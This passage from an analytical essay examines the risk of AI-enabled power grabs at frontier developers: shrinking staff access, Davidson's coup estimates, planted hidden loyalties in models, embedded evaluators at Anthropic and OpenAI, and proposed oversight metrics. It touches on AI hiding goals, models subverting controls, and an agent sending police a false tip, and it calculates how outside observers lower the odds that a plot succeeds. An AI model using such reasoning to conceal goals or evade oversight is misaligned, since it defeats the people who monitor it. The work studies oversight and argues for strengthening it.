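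Rival developers are another obstacle. Davidson suggests that two companies' models could inspect each other for hidden loyalties, or that one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. Judging by Epoch AI's index, the leading companies are currently close in capability, so any government that needed help against one of them could turn to its rivals' models and staff.

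That balance might not last. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone produces three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. If so, a developer that fully automated its research four months before its rivals would be as far ahead of them as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent for a few paragraphs. A company that has fully automated its research is also the most likely to have very few people left who know what it is doing. Rivals and staff may therefore both offer the least protection at the same time.

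Plotters would not have to defeat a whole army, either. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to, because hardly anyone wants to fight on the losing side. On this view, control of 10% of a country's automated forces could be enough if the other 90% did nothing. Plotters at a software company would still need to acquire some force, because the company starts with none.

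For this reason, the most dangerous small coalition might include people outside the company. A president or a general commands soldiers but lacks exclusive access to the best AI, while a chief executive has the AI but no soldiers. Three people at a developer and three in a government could together have both. The developer's staff would then also be a check on the government, since officials who wanted a model without safeguards would need somebody to provide it. In 2023 that request would have had to go through many engineers, but if only five people ran the developer, it might go through just one.

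In August 2025, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up". The estimate covers coups by presidents as well as by companies. He described it as roughly two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and added that the estimate should perhaps be higher. It is useful mainly as a sign that someone who has studied the subject closely considers a coup unlikely but far from negligible.

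A leader who replaced almost everyone with agents would also have to trust the agents. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argues that an executive who plants a secret loyalty in an AI has shown that AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether it is hiding some from the executive too. Even a 5% chance of that might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson is only partly convinced, because a company that sells a model widely has presumably already accepted that risk. But he agrees that the worry would make some leaders hesitate, and in 2026 they had good reason for it. It would be dangerous to rely on an agent like the one that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

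## Whether companies would run with so few, and what would show it

Distrust of agents is only one reason a company might keep far more people than it needs. A handful of people might be able to run the technical stack years before a handful actually does. The forecasts and benchmarks bear only on when this becomes possible. When it happens depends on what managers want, and most managers have good reasons to keep their staff.

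A power grab could happen before the second date. A secret plot gets easier as fewer people have working access, that is, can log in, see what the machines are doing and change it. That number can fall while the company grows. A developer might expand from 5,000 employees to 8,000 while cutting the number with access to its main systems from 300 to 12. To outsiders, it would seem to need more people than ever.

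### Why a company would keep its people

The engineers who run the stack cost little compared with the machines. A hundred of them at $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on computing per day in the third quarter of 2026. They would therefore cover their wages by preventing the loss of one day's computing a year. Saving on wages is a poor reason to cut them, even if agents could do nearly all of their work.

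Agents also make each person more productive, which can be a reason to hire. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect people's work to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could stay high or even rise while some jobs, such as setting the direction of research, still need a person. If they are right, headcount will give very little warning, because it could keep climbing until AI can do the last of those jobs and then drop quickly.

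Customers are another reason. In the Educating Silicon essay *Capability is Half the Constraint*, the founder of a startup called Pointy goes through the company's 99 jobs and guesses which ones the AI of 2028 could replace. The total falls only to 79. Data cleaning goes from ten people to none and customer support from eight to two, but engineering only from 12 to 11, because the founder would keep the engineers and ship more. The largest group, 50 telephone salespeople, stays in the total because the founder can't tell whether anyone would take a sales call from an AI. If people would, the cut could reach 70%.

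This is one person's guess about a company that sold a hardware device, so the 20% is weak evidence about Anthropic, but the reasoning behind it is more useful. Educating Silicon points out that a company controls how its own departments use agents but can't control whether customers and investors will deal with them. Most work on the technical stack happens inside the company, so a developer could hand that work to agents years before it could do without its sales force, with little effect on its headcount.

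The law requires a listed company to have a few people at the top, but it doesn't require engineers. Liability probably protects more jobs than this requirement does, because after an accident a company would rather show a court that a named engineer approved the change than explain that one AI agent approved another's work.

### Why it might cut access anyway

Companies have legitimate security and secrecy reasons to cut staff access. Every account that can reach the model weights is a target for theft. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a company with 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of losing at least one, while a company with 20 has a 2% chance. Anthropic also removed much of METR's evidence to avoid helping its rivals, and a company that worries about what it tells METR will presumably also worry about what its own staff could take to their next job.

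As the work speeds up, people could drop out of it without anyone deciding to cut their access. Suppose a developer makes 2,000 changes a day to its software, a proper review takes 15 minutes, and each reviewer can do five hours of review a day. The company needs 100 reviewers. If output then grows eightfold, as Anthropic's code output has since 2024, it needs 800. It can hire 700 more people, shorten the reviews, or let agents approve most of the changes. Under competitive pressure, few companies would hire the 700. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, so the remaining reviews could get worse too.

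Some leaders will also like having more control. *What fully automated firms will look like* lists as an advantage that copies of one chief executive would never pursue goals other than the company's. It also predicts that the company's shareholders would know roughly nothing compared with the AIs inside it. An owner might well want such loyal copies, but with shareholders that uninformed, nobody would be in a position to object.

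A frontier developer will most likely still employ thousands of people for some years after a handful could run its stack, because the reasons to keep people are mostly reasons to keep them on the payroll. Fewer and fewer of those employees will probably be able to see what the stack is doing, since the reasons to cut are mostly reasons to restrict access.

### WhatsApp and Twitter

Two companies that predate AI agents give some idea of how few people a large service needs. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014, WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users and 55 employees, 32 of them engineers, or 14 million monthly users per engineer. About 70% of the users were active on a given day, or 5.7 million per employee. Twitter had about 32,000 daily users per employee in 2022, so WhatsApp had roughly 180 times as many.

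WhatsApp managed with 55 people by doing very little. It sold no advertising, added features slowly and rented its servers from a hosting company, whose technicians aren't counted in the 55. Its engineers had also built the system themselves. Still, three days after the sale was announced, a faulty router took the service down for about three and a half hours, roughly 40% of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year.

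WhatsApp is good evidence that serving hundreds of millions of people doesn't by itself require a large staff. It is much weaker evidence about a frontier developer, which has to train a replacement for its main product every few months. WhatsApp's staff were more like a crew that keeps one existing model running, and there were still 55 of them, far more than five.

Twitter's site survived a sudden, large cut in staff, though many people had expected it to collapse. The company had about 7,500 employees when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. He dismissed about half of them within days, and in April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 were left, a cut of 80%.

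Twitter did seem to break more often. In February 2023 The New York Times reported that the monitoring group NetBlocks had counted at least four widespread outages that month, compared with nine in the whole of 2022. At the 2022 rate, a given month would have less than a 1% chance of four or more outages, and a year would have about an 8% chance of including such a month. The 8% figure is the fairer one to use, because journalists write about bad months. But the outages continued. On 6 March a change to the system that lets programs exchange data with Twitter broke links and images across the site. The newsletter Platformer reported that a single engineer had been working on the project, and Musk blamed brittle code.

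Musk also didn't know exactly whom he needed. Bloomberg reported that Twitter asked dozens of the people it had dismissed to come back. A developer could make the same mistake, and it might not be able to rehire people who had joined a rival.

The episode at Twitter most relevant to a power grab came in mid-November 2022, when Musk told the remaining staff to commit to long hours at high intensity or leave. Hundreds left, and the site stayed up. At OpenAI a year later, the threat of a walkout led the board to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman. The two cases differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different outcomes is that Twitter's owner wanted most of the staff to go and its software was mature enough to run without them. A frontier developer with good AI agents might come to resemble Twitter in both respects.

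Twitter still had 1,500 people, 300 times as many as a crew of five, but they had no AI agents to help them. They also had nothing like model weights to guard. If someone copies a developer's weights, the developer can't undo it, whereas a social network can recover from an hour of failures.

### Observers from outside

While companies give agents more of the work, two of them have begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get employee-like access. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

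METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic are better than before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October but began under the old arrangement. It was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic no longer has a veto, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions. If it does, METR can tell readers so and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

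Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. The argument also applies to insiders who misuse a model, since they would have no reason to release it first.

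OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms for the others.

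| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect it | two reports, which can use staff conversations only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring systems | findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
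| Transluce, on site for six weeks | how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is less than Sam Altman promised in September, when he too spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage an engineer who wanted to report something quietly. OpenAI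 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These observers don't change the minimum crew, because they don't operate anything. They add to the minimum coalition only if they would notice a plot and could tell someone in time. Their effect depends almost entirely on what they can see. Suppose a plot needs five insiders, each with a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that none of them refuses is 59%. With one observer who has a 10% chance of noticing the plot and would certainly raise the alarm, the chance that nobody refuses or raises the alarm is 53%. With six such observers looking at different things, it is 31%.

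At Anthropic, the assessors can probably see enough to matter. A leader there who wanted to use the models secretly would have to hide it from METR's six-person team as well as from the staff. The six share an employer and would probably act together, so they add perhaps one person to the coalition the leader would need, rather than six. At OpenAI, the assessors add close to zero for most plots, because they are looking for misbehavior by models rather than by executives. METR or Apollo might find a hidden loyalty if someone planted it in the training run they were examining, but a few people misusing an existing model for six weeks would fall outside every scope in the table.

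Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR's access provides no check, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR does disclose that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with such ties would often have to step aside, and a friend may hesitate longer before raising an alarm. But Gyges overstates the problem of revocation, because if Anthropic suddenly ended METR's access, that would itself alert people outside. Outside access is a weaker check at OpenAI, where a plotter could wait for the pilots to end.

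A report published months later, after redactions, would also come too late to stop a plot that takes six weeks. A right to warn the board or a government immediately would protect against a power grab better than a right to publish.

### Signs worth measuring

The observers might be most useful for checking numbers that companies don't want to publish. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and how this affects oversight. They are interested in the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Their measures concern research, but several also apply to operations. For example, they suggest that companies keep a list of the actions AI may take with each level of human approval, including none. They consider this one of the most feasible measures to start with.

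Five numbers would be better indicators than headcount of how close a developer is to running on a handful of people, but none of the developers seems to publish any of them.

| Sign | What it would show | Nearest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| People with administrator rights | how many could change or misuse the systems, and how many could see someone else do it | none |
| Share of production changes that no person reviewed | how much the company already trusts agents to act alone | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's production code, but this leaves out who reviews it |
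| Escalation rate | how much human work the agents leave | OpenAI's agents succeed without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs |
| Size of the on-call rota | how many people the company thinks it needs in an emergency | none for a frontier developer |
| Drills with a reduced crew | whether a handful could really keep the stack running | none |

Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. The number of administrators might fall because the company has improved its security, which would be good if the reviewers kept their access. It would be more worrying if the rota shrank at the same time and agents began to approve one another's changes. A company can also make the share of unreviewed changes look small by having people approve changes without reading them. Someone who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends at most 72 seconds on each, on average, so the time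 spent per review matters as much as the number of changes reviewed.

Chan and colleagues want companies to record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI work in a sample, what defects it had and when someone found them. These records would help reveal mistakes that an escalation rate leaves out. If escalations fell while defects that surface after release became more common, the company would know that its agents were not simply getting better. This is also one of the most laborious measures on the list, because people and agents often write parts of the same code.

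Companies have some fair reasons to keep these figures private. A company that announced having only eight administrators would be telling thieves how few people they need to trick or bribe. Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, possibly as averages for the whole industry. Averages would be useless here because they would hide the companies of concern, which are those with very few administrators. If four developers had 300, 250, 200 and 150 administrators and a fifth had five, the average would be 181. A better compromise might be for each company to say publicly whether it has more than 50 administrators and let observers such as METR check the exact number.

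Drills would be the most direct evidence. A company could let five people and their agents run the stack for a week, introduce some faults without warning, and count how often the crew had to call for help. Even if a crew got through 30 days without calling anyone, the true chance of needing help could still be nearly 10% a day, or about four calls in six weeks. Repeated drills would give a more precise estimate. The company's leaders would also learn from them whether they could ignore a walkout, so the staff and the board have as much reason as the leaders to want the results.
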